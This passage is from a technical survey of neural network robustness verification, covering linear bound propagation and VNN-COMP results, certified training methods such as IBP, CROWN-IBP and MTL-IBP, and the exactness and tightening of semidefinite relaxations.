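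Both versions are faster than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found that complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, repeating the full bound propagation can take 10 seconds per case, while recalculating the stored bounds over a smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

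Clipping reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. A more typical figure may be the saving of more than 50% in problem size and running time that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* for networks that prove the stability of a controller.

### Linear verifiers in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. A verifier gets points for proving a property or finding a counterexample within the time limit, and loses many more for a wrong answer. On each benchmark the best verifier scores 100.

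The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all the CROWN methods described above. In 2025 it came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best verifiers were converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on GPUs. Ladner and colleagues came to the same conclusion in 2026, when the main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems:

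| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck also uses optimised slopes and branch-and-bound on a GPU. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The methods listed for the verifiers in both years did not include a semidefinite relaxation.

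SuperSimple runs only a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows what the other techniques add to optimised slopes. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. The choice of problems exaggerates this difference, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks. SuperSimple proved nothing on either, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties. Branching added little on nine networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, where the benchmark's proposers set a deliberately short limit of about 30 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties on these networks and SuperSimple proved 21.

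One benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of unstable neurons directly. It takes an existing network and makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. For example, an always-on neuron with pre-activation $z$ outputs $z$ itself, which equals

$$t+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-z)$$

for any number $t$. If $t$ lies inside the neuron's range, both new neurons are unstable. With a range from 0 to 2 and $t=1$, the triangles allow a value of $0.5$ at $z=1$, where the original neuron had no error at all. The benchmark mixes original and altered networks, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems. SuperSimple proved 28 of the 96 true properties, and PyRAT, which does branch, proved 70. The best branching methods can therefore cope with some added instability, at least on these fairly small networks.

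The competition mostly uses boxes as input sets, so we can infer little from these results about the $\ell_2$ ball, where Chiu and colleagues found that bound propagation can be much looser. The $\ell_\infty$ problem isn't fully solved either. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=2/255$, the standard network had 658 timeouts and a wider version had 1,433, although at $\epsilon=8/255$ the two had nearly the same number. At the smaller $\epsilon$, the wider network's verified accuracy was 60.3%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% if it is robust on every image that timed out.

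## Training networks so that cheap bounds suffice, from 2018

Besides tightening the relaxation, researchers can certify more images by training the network so that a loose but fast bound is already positive. This approach, called certified training, is the strongest argument against computing tight bounds. If one pass of interval arithmetic can certify a network, there is little reason to spend 25 minutes per image on a semidefinite program.

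### From a bound to a training loss

Ordinary training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy. If $m_i$ is the margin over rival class $i$, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_i e^{-m_i}\Bigr),$$

which falls as the margins grow. Certified training replaces each margin with a proven lower bound over the perturbation set. The result is at least as large as the loss at any allowed input, so lowering it limits the worst-case loss. The bounds come from sums, products and maxima, and backpropagation can therefore compute their gradients with respect to the weights. PGD training instead uses the loss at an attacked input, which may not be the worst one.

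The two-neuron example shows how this changes a network. Give $x_2$ a trainable weight $v$ between 0 and 1, so that the margin is

$$2.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+v\,x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-v\,x_2).$$

The true worst-case margin is $0.5$ for every such $v$. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of $0.5-2v$, and the triangle relaxation gives $0.5-v$. Starting from the original network, where $v=1$, training on the interval bound shrinks $v$, and interval arithmetic certifies the input once $v<\tfrac14$. This makes the network easier to verify but no more robust. It also makes the network respond less to $x_2$, which in a real classifier might carry information needed to classify clean images. The triangle bound restricts the weight less, since it certifies the input once $v<\tfrac12$.

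Certified training also reduces the number of unstable neurons. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main training methods under the same conditions and estimated the share of unstable neurons by sampling perturbations. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, interval training left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Interval training also tends to switch neurons off altogether, so that they contribute nothing to the classification.

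### Interval training and CROWN-IBP

Wong and Kolter trained an MNIST classifier with their dual bound and proved that no attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ could raise its error above 5.8%, compared with 35% for Raghunathan and colleagues' first certificate. Training took about five hours on one GPU and required between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used interval arithmetic instead, a method known as interval bound propagation (IBP), and showed that a network can adapt during training until even these loose bounds become tight. The training schedule matters a great deal. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how the original method raised $\epsilon$ from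 zero over hundreds of passes through the training data while shifting the weight from the clean loss to the interval loss.

The published version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019), raised the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.8% to 32.0% at $\epsilon=8/255$, where each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. It also trained a network on ImageNet pictures reduced to $64\times64$ pixels. Verified accuracy was only 6.1% at $\epsilon=1/255$, but a constant classifier would reach 0.1%.

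CROWN-IBP combines the two kinds of bound, using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward pass only for the output. This avoids the part of CROWN that takes the most computation. During training, the method can then move gradually to pure intervals. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced it and reported consistently better results than with intervals alone. The paper also reported, from correspondence with Gowal's team, that an earlier verified accuracy of 31.6% on CIFAR-10 had needed an extra loss from PGD attacks and was about 27% without it. Later methods were built mainly on this combination of attacks and intervals.

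### The paradox of certified training

In practice, tighter relaxations are often worse for training, although the toy example suggests they should be better because they restrict the weights less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional MNIST network with several relaxations and verified each result at $\epsilon=0.3$ with the relaxation used in training. To measure tightness, they took a normally trained network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation certified as $\epsilon$ grew, and computed the area under the curve.

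| Relaxation | Tightness | Verified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the move to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation uses intervals for unstable neurons but keeps the exact linear relations for everything else. It is provably tighter than intervals, so on any given network it certifies every image that intervals certify. This includes the best network that interval training could find, so with a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would never give a worse result than training with intervals. Its worse results in practice must therefore come from gradient descent failing to find good weights.

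Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the output be $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, where $w$ is trainable. For $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, the true minimum is 1, and intervals give exactly that. For $w$ just below 0, CROWN's area rule uses the flat lower line and also gives 1. For $w$ just above 0, it uses the sloping line and gives $w$, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ increases past 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron becomes stable.

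They call the other proposed cause sensitivity. Suppose training moves the first-layer weights a distance $\delta$ along the gradient. Interval bounds are then piecewise linear in $\delta$. In CROWN and DeepZ, the slope $u/(u-l)$ also depends on $\delta$, and later layers multiply and add such fractions, so the final bound is a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$. With three hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, their formula gives a worst-case degree of 18 million. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

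The most direct evidence about jumps comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened the intervals. Widening every ReLU's input range by 2 at each end reduced the MNIST network's verified accuracy to 73.4%. They then widened the ranges by varying amounts of at most 2, which made the bounds tighter but added jumps. Accuracy rose to 78.3% with one jump per unit but fell to 24.9% on average with 300 jumps per unit. When the widening was only 0.01, the jumps did no harm, so their size matters as well as their number.

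The two properties explain the usual success of intervals better than they explain the ranking of the other methods. Intervals had the highest verified accuracy in five of six comparisons across four datasets, and CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead in the sixth. However, on a fully connected MNIST network, CROWN-IBP reached 70.5% despite having both unfavourable properties, while hBox, which has only one of them, the jumps, reached 57.0%.

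The tighter relaxations proved hard to repair. For example, always using CROWN's sloping line removes the jump described above but creates another where a neuron becomes always off. Removing that one too makes the relaxation much looser. None of the modifications Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than intervals. Mao and colleagues mention later work that smooths the loss to make tight relaxations easier to train with, but still found intervals most effective.

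### Combining attacks with intervals

Most recent methods train with a loss that is not a bound at all. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{interval}},$$

in which a smaller $\alpha$ restricts the weights less. SABR runs an attack and then applies interval arithmetic to a small box near the attacked input instead of the whole perturbation set. The average may be lower than the true worst-case loss, and the small box may miss the worst input. Neither makes the certificates unsound, because a verifier checks the full set after training.

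Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network with the same architecture as the student but trained against PGD attacks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities even when the student's input is under attack. Both methods add interval bounds to keep the student verifiable.

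The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the same seven-layer convolutional design, with clean accuracy listed before verified accuracy. The last row comes from the networks Kaulen submitted to the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Training method | $\epsilon=2/255$ | $\epsilon=8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, from CTBench | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP, from CTBench | 67.6% / 57.1% | 48.3% / 32.6% |
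| MTL-IBP, from CTBench | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 competition | 83.5% / 66.0% | 57.2% / 35.5% |

At the smaller perturbation size, the newer methods gain about ten percentage points of verified accuracy over interval bounds, and clean accuracy rises even more. At the larger size, verified accuracy has barely improved, although clean accuracy has risen by almost nine points. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress there has stalled. SortNet, an architecture built to have a small Lipschitz constant, reached 40.4% verified accuracy, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this size.

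Some of the reported progress came from poorly tuned baselines. In published results on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$, the best recent method left 8.15% fewer images uncertified than intervals did. When Mao and colleagues tuned and verified all the methods the same way, the difference was 2.48%. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned the older methods further. Their CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=2/255$ reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% verified accuracy, well above the CTBench result.

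Published accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because researchers often choose the training settings that do best on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments for comparability, then chose the settings again using held-out training images. With the new settings, every method had a worse trade-off between clean and verified accuracy at $\epsilon=2/255$.

### The best bound for verification

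Interval bounds are a good choice for training, but a tighter method can prove much more about the trained network. For the original MTL-IBP network at $\epsilon=2/255$, Kaulen and colleagues report verified accuracy of 51.4% with fast incomplete methods and 63.2% with branch-and-bound. At $\epsilon=8/255$, the difference was less than one percentage point (34.6% against 35.4%).

Mao and colleagues explain this difference by comparing the width of interval bounds with that of the best possible bounds on a local linear approximation of the network. At small perturbation sizes, the networks with the highest verified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. Recent training methods constrain these networks less and rely on branch-and-bound to verify them. At large perturbation sizes, training makes the interval bounds much tighter, so a better verifier helps less.

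An even tighter relaxation could certify only slightly more images on these networks, because most images that survive attack are already certified. For MTL-IBP in CTBench, 67.7% of images survived attack at $\epsilon=2/255$ and 36.0% at $\epsilon=8/255$, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified share by at most 3.3 and 0.6 percentage points. A longer time limit often makes little difference too. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 for the MTL-IBP networks at $\epsilon=2/255$, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 and the best trade-offs stayed the same.

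### What certified training costs

The gap is much larger on networks with no certified training, which often classify more accurately. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 design in the table has a clean accuracy of 91.3%. The best certified networks score about 8 points lower at $\epsilon=2/255$ and 34 points lower at $\epsilon=8/255$. The drop in accuracy depends on the task. On MNIST at $\epsilon=0.1$, MTL-IBP reached 99.2% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

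Making the network verifiable causes much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, since adversarial training loses less. De Palma compared students with their PGD-trained teachers, using branch-and-bound with up to 600 seconds per image and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The verified accuracies below cover the first 500 test images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
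|---|---|---|---|
| Student, $\epsilon=2/255$ | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher, $\epsilon=2/255$ | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student, $\epsilon=8/255$ | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Teacher, $\epsilon=8/255$ | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |

The teachers classify more images correctly, both clean and under attack, but the verifier can prove almost nothing about their robustness. If a verifier could close most of the gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy, the teacher would be the better choice, with a stronger guarantee and up to 23 points more clean accuracy. Such proofs may not exist, because a stronger attack might break more of the images. But the semidefinite relaxation did close most of a similar gap on the small PGD-trained MNIST network from 2018.

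Certified training also doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network without retraining it. Even when retraining is possible, the methods above target the $\ell_\infty$ box. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to this box because they knew of no scalable, deterministic certified training method for other perturbation sets. For the $\ell_2$ ball, De Palma instead points to networks with small Lipschitz constants and to randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

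## Where the semidefinite relaxation is exact, where it loosens, and how cuts tighten it, from 2020

On the small networks of 2018, the semidefinite relaxation certified most of the images that survived attack. From 2020, researchers worked out when its bound is exact and why it loosens in deeper networks, and proposed several kinds of extra constraint to tighten it.

### When the relaxation is exact

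In the vector picture of the relaxation, each value in the network becomes a vector whose component along a fixed unit vector $\vec e$ is the value itself. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, starts from the fact that the relaxation is exact when all the vectors in its solution lie along $\vec e$. The matrix $P$ then has rank one and describes a real run of the network. Zhang also requires this solution to be unique, because when there are several solutions, a solver usually returns a mixture of higher rank.

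Zhang turns the certification problem around. Instead of fixing the perturbation size and minimising the margin, the problem is to find the smallest perturbation, in straight-line distance, that changes the network's answer. A lower bound on that distance certifies every $\ell_2$ ball with a smaller radius. The theorems cover a modified version of this problem, which Zhang calls its least-squares restriction. It asks for the smallest perturbation that brings the last hidden layer's outputs $f(x)$ within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target $\hat z$:

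$$\min_x\;\|x-\hat x\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-\hat z\|_2\le\rho .$$

In the original problem, the outputs only have to reach the half-space where the margin is zero or negative. A half-space is the limit of a ball whose radius grows without bound while its centre moves away, so the modified problem approaches the original one as $\rho\to\infty$.

### One neuron: a spherical cap and a hyperboloid

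With a single neuron, the problem is to minimise $|x-\hat x|$ subject to $|\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\hat z|\le\rho$. Zhang solves its relaxation in two steps.

The first step fixes the input vector $\vec x$ and looks for the allowed output vector nearest to the target $\hat z\,\vec e$. Zhang writes the ReLU condition as $h(h-x)\le0$, which is equivalent to the equation once $h\ge0$ and $h\ge x$ hold. The output vector therefore lies in a solid ball that has the segment from the origin to $\vec x$ as its diameter, and the two linear inequalities cut this ball down to a spherical cap. The distance from the target to the cap is

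$$\max\Bigl\{\max(0,\vec x\cdot\vec e)-\hat z,\;\;\bigl\|\hat z\,\vec e-\tfrac12\vec x\bigr\|-\tfrac12\|\vec x\|\Bigr\}.$$

The left expression gives the distance when the target is below the cap, and the right one when it is above.

The second step finds the input vector nearest to $\hat x\,\vec e$ for which this distance is at most $\rho$. Doubling the right expression turns the condition into

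$$\|\vec x-2\hat z\,\vec e\|-\|\vec x\|\;\le\;2\rho .$$

Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola, or a hyperboloid in more dimensions. Here the fixed points are the origin and $2\hat z\,\vec e$. If $0<\rho<\hat z$, the surface crosses the axis through $\vec e$ at $(\hat z-\rho)\,\vec e$ and bends back around the origin. When the clean input $\hat x\,\vec e$ is below this crossing point, the crossing point is the true answer. If $\hat x\,\vec e$ is only slightly below it, the crossing point is also the nearest point of the surface, and the relaxation is exact. If $\hat x\,\vec e$ is further down, the sides of the hyperboloid are closer than the crossing point, and the relaxation's solution is off the axis.

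Zhang's one-neuron theorem gives the boundary between these cases. The relaxation is exact if and only if

$$\rho\ge|\hat z|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho<\frac{\hat z}{1-\min(0,\hat x/\hat z)} .$$

When $\rho\ge|\hat z|$, the hyperboloid opens out into a half-space and has no sides for the solution to reach.

Take $\hat z=1$ and $\hat x=-1$. For $\rho<1$, the nearest input that works is $1-\rho$, at a distance of $2-\rho$. The theorem's threshold is $\tfrac12$, so it classes the relaxation as loose for $\tfrac12\le\rho<1$. To see how loose, let $s$ be the component of $\vec x$ along $\vec e$ and $t$ the length of its sideways part. The hyperboloid is

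$$\frac{(1-s)^2}{\rho^2}-\frac{t^2}{1-\rho^2}=1,$$

and the squared distance from a point on it to $-\vec e$ is

$$(1+s)^2+t^2\;=\;3+\rho^2-4(1-s)+\frac{(1-s)^2}{\rho^2}.$$

This is smallest at $1-s=2\rho^2$. The relevant part of the surface has $1-s\ge\rho$, so the minimum lies on it only if $\rho\ge\tfrac12$. In that case the relaxed distance is $\sqrt{3(1-\rho^2)}$. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ it is $1.5$, which equals the true distance, and the gap widens as $\rho$ increases. At $\rho=0.8$ the true distance is $1.2$ and the relaxed one is about $1.04$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the true distance approaches 1 but the relaxed one falls to zero, so the bound certifies almost nothing.

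In the solution at $\rho=0.8$, the relaxed input has the value $-0.28$, for which a real neuron would output 0. But the input vector also has a sideways part of about $0.75$, which allows the relaxed output to have the value $0.24$, close enough to the target.

### One layer

For one hidden layer with weights $W$ and no offsets, Zhang proves exactness under either of two conditions. One is that $\rho\ge\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W\hat x)-\hat z\|$. The clean input then already meets the target, and the smallest perturbation is zero. The other condition is

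$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\|W\|^2\,\bigl\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\bigr\|_\infty ,$$

where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. Suppose two neurons each copy one input, so that $W$ is the identity and $\kappa=1$, and the target is $(1,1)$. With $\rho=0.1$, the theorem guarantees an exact answer whenever both clean inputs lie between $-4$ and $6$.

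These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are restrictive. Every target output must be positive, and $WW^\top$ must be invertible, which requires at least as many inputs as neurons. If some neurons have nearly the same weights, $\kappa$ is large and the theorem covers only very small $\rho$. Certification corresponds to very large $\rho$, so the theorem does not imply that the semidefinite certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer. In the two-neuron example, which has one hidden layer, the relaxation over the box gave a margin of $0.086$ instead of $0.5$.

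### A second layer

Zhang explains the effect of depth with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. This equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so the second ReLU doesn't change the network's output, but it does change the relaxation. With one layer, the output vector $\vec h$ has to lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around the target. With two layers, the first layer's output vector only has to lie beyond a hyperboloid, for the same reason that the input vector did before.

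For $\hat x<0$, if $\vec h$ makes an angle $\theta$ with $\vec e$, the nearest input vector is at a distance of

$$\|\vec h\|+|\hat x|\cos\theta .$$

Tilting $\vec h$ away from $\vec e$ reduces the second term. In the ball, a tilted vector also has to be longer, which can cancel the gain. The hyperboloid bends around the origin, so a vector that reaches it can tilt with hardly any increase in length.

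In the example with $\hat z=1$ and $\hat x=-1$, the points on the hyperboloid satisfy $\|\vec h\|=(1-\rho^2)/(\rho+\cos\theta)$. At $\rho=\tfrac14$, the single-layer relaxation gives the exact distance, $1.75$. Adding the redundant second ReLU lowers the distance to $1.69$, attained at $\cos\theta\approx0.72$. By the same calculation, the two-layer bound is loose for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, whereas the single-layer bound is exact for $\rho$ up to $\tfrac12$.

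Zhang tested the relaxation on 1,000 instances built from MNIST digits, each with one image as the clean input and the layer's outputs on another image as the target. Zhang counted the relaxation as exact if the solution's largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the next one. On a convolutional network, it was exact in every case for the first layer alone and in no case for two or more layers. A smaller network with layers of 50 neurons followed the same general pattern, and its single-layer relaxation was most often loose at intermediate $\rho$, as the theorem suggests. The result for the convolutional network depends partly on the solver, which searches for a local optimum and could miss an exact solution. Zhang reports that the solver consistently found one whenever the relaxation was tight, but has no proof that it always will. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

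Zhang also tested a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, increasing $\rho$ to bring the problem closer to the original attack problem. The relaxation was exact for $\rho$ from $0.07$ to $0.4$ and from 60 upward, and loose in between. Even where it was loose, the input it returned always fooled the network.

### Why pre-activation bounds matter so much

Zhang's formulation puts no limits on the ranges of hidden neurons, so nothing directly restricts how far their vectors tilt. The 2018 relaxation does include such limits. If a value $x$ has a proven range from $l$ to $u$, its vector lies in a ball, and its sideways part $\vec x_\perp$ satisfies

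$$\|\vec x_\perp\|^2\;\le\;(x-l)(u-x).$$

The vector for a value at either end of its range cannot tilt, but in the middle of a wide range it can tilt a lot. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs $h = 1$ and the next neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$, whose true value is 0. With a proven range of 0 to 2 for $h$, the sideways part of its vector has length at most 1, and the relaxation allows the next neuron to output up to $0.5$. With a proven range of 0 to 4, the sideways part can reach $\sqrt3$ and the output can reach $0.87$. When a neuron sums many such values, their sideways parts can all point the same way, so the errors can add up.

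Loose ranges weaken the bounds most in deep networks, because interval arithmetic widens the ranges at every layer and each layer's tilts feed into the next. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio report results for the semidefinite program of Batten and colleagues with two kinds of range. This program, labelled the layered SDP in the comparison below, includes the triangles' upper lines and splits the matrix by layer. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, it certified 60% of images with interval arithmetic and 75% with symbolic ranges, which come from passing linear functions through the network. With eight hidden layers, the figures were 22% and 35%. Symbolic ranges made no difference on the 2018 network LP-NN, which has only one hidden layer.

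### Non-convex cuts

Better ranges limit the tilt but do not remove it. In a real network, the entry of $P$ that stands for the square of a value equals that square, but the semidefinite condition only requires the entry to be at least that large. More generally, if $t$ is any weighted sum of the network's values and $s$ stands for $t^2$, the relaxation guarantees $s\ge t^2$ but not $s\le t^2$. The second inequality is not convex, so a verifier cannot simply add it.

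Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, approximate it with straight lines. If $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then $s$ lies on or below the line through $(l,l^2)$ and $(u,u^2)$:

$$s\;\le\;(l+u)\,t-l\,u .$$

The line is above the parabola by up to $(u-l)^2/4$. Dividing the interval into $Q$ equal pieces, each with its own line, makes the largest error $Q^2$ times smaller. However, the constraints then require a point to lie in one of several regions, and this condition is not convex either. The smallest convex region that contains all the pieces is the one under the original line, so the division does not tighten the convex relaxation for $t$ and $s$ alone.

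The gain comes from combining each piece with the other constraints of the relaxation. Ma and Sojoudi's algorithm works as follows:

1. Solve the semidefinite program.
2. Find directions $t$ in which the solution violates $s\le t^2$ the most, and solve two more semidefinite programs for the range of each.
3. For each direction, solve a linear program that looks for a single inequality that holds in every piece but excludes the current solution.
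4. Add the inequalities it finds and solve again.

No round can make the bound worse, and the bound approaches the exact answer as the numbers of pieces and rounds grow without limit.

Ma and Sojoudi tested the method on classifiers for the Iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower. With five hidden layers, the plain semidefinite program certified every input. With ten, it certified none, and adding cuts raised the share to 80%. With fifteen, the plain program again certified none, and adding cuts raised the share to 60% with five pieces and 100% with twenty. Checking one input on the ten-layer network took 143 to 166 seconds, more than half of it spent on the linear programs. The results support the explanation of the gap, but only on a very small problem, and Ma and Sojoudi did not compare the method with a linear verifier. Each linear program has a variable for every entry of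 the matrix, so the method would be hard to use even on a small MNIST network.

### Products of linear constraints

Another way to restrict the entries of $P$ is to multiply constraints that the relaxation already contains. This is the reformulation-linearisation technique, or RLT. Take an input $x$ between $l$ and $u$ and a neuron output $h$ between $L$ and $U$. Both $h-L$ and $u-x$ are non-negative, so their product is too:

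$$(h-L)(u-x)\ge0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P[hx]\;\le\;u\,P[h]+L\,P[x]-L\,u .$$

Expanding the product leaves only one quadratic term, $hx$, which already has an entry in $P$. The cut is therefore linear in the variables of the semidefinite program.

The cut's effect can be seen on the first neuron of the two-neuron example, $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$. At $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.5$, the true output is 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 1. The semidefinite relaxation allows up to $0.87$, by tilting both input vectors in the same direction. In that solution $P[hx_1]$ is $1.18$ and $P[h]$ is $0.87$. A real network can't produce these values, because $x_1\le 1$ and $h\ge 0$ imply $hx_1\le h$. Adding the cut $P[hx_1]\le P[h]$ excludes this solution and lowers the largest allowed output to $0.75$. The tightest convex region for this neuron allows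 up to $0.5$.

Some products add nothing, as Ma and Sojoudi had already proved for the square $(h-z)^2\ge0$, which the other constraints imply. The useful products are numerous. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add cuts that link a neuron to the neurons in the layer before it, three for every weight between two layers. They add the cuts for the largest weights first, because these weights have the most influence on the neuron's value. In tests on random networks, the first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement.

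With 20% of the cuts and symbolic ranges, the method certified 90% of images on the network with five hidden layers and 70% on the one with eight. The layered SDP certified 75% and 35%. With interval ranges, the cuts raised the share from 60% to 82% on the smaller network and from 22% to 56% on the larger one, so on both networks they helped more than switching from interval to symbolic ranges did. The cuts also increased the time per image from 32 minutes to about 55 on the smaller network and from two hours to about three on the larger one.

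The paper's abstract highlights an improvement from 0% to 82% of images certified at $\epsilon=0.1$ on a much larger network, with seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The 0% comes from the standard linear program. Plain interval arithmetic certified 80% of images on the same network, because CROWN-IBP training had made the interval bounds tight. The semidefinite program certified two percentage points more than interval arithmetic and took 98 minutes per image.

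### The exact problem behind the relaxations

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* asks what a relaxation would need in order to be exact. It describes each neuron by two numbers, its output $h$ and the difference $g=h-z$ between output and pre-activation. A real ReLU satisfies

$$h\ge0,\qquad g\ge0,\qquad hg=0 .$$

The semidefinite relaxation can violate the last equation because errors in the separate pieces $v_kv_k^\top$ of $P$ can cancel. If no piece has a negative entry, they cannot cancel, because a sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero. A matrix that can be decomposed into such pieces is called completely positive.

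The weighted sums between layers also have to hold in every piece. For a linear equation $a^\top v=c$, it is enough to impose the equation and its square. Let $\xi_k$ be the entry of piece $k$ that stands for the constant 1, so that $\sum_k\xi_k^2=1$. The equation then requires $\sum_k\xi_k\,a^\top v_k=c$, and its square requires $\sum_k(a^\top v_k)^2=c^2$. Together they give

$$\sum_k\bigl(a^\top v_k-c\,\xi_k\bigr)^2\;=\;c^2-2c^2+c^2\;=\;0,$$

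so every term is zero and every piece satisfies the equation. With these constraints, the minimum over completely positive matrices equals the true worst-case margin.

The resulting problem is convex but no easier than the original, since testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The simplest relaxation requires $P$ to be positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Such a matrix is called doubly non-negative, and the relaxed problem is again a semidefinite program.

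The two-neuron example shows what the second requirement adds. In the solution that gave the bound of $0.086$, the differences are

$$\vec g_1=0.207\,\vec e-0.5\,\vec x_2,\qquad \vec g_2=0.207\,\vec e+0.5\,\vec x_2 .$$

In this solution, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are both positive, but the value that stands for their product is $0.043-0.25=-0.207$. The doubly non-negative relaxation excludes this solution and gives a tighter bound. None of the RLT cuts that Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio used excludes it. They left out the cut $g_1g_2\ge0$ because they thought the semidefinite condition implies it. That is true for the product of a neuron's $g$ with itself but false for two different neurons, as the value of $-0.207$ shows. The doubly non-negative relaxation also makes RLT cuts unnecessary in principle. If a verifier writes each range limit as an equation with a non-negative slack variable and also imposes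 the squared equation, the products of those limits follow.

The paper tested these ideas on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. The doubly non-negative relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact, while the 2018 relaxation was never exact. Removing the non-negativity constraint from the doubly non-negative relaxation made its bounds useless, with relative errors from 243 to about 51,000. The 2018 relaxation also allows negative entries, but its errors were far smaller because it includes range limits for the neurons, further evidence of how much semidefinite bounds depend on those limits.

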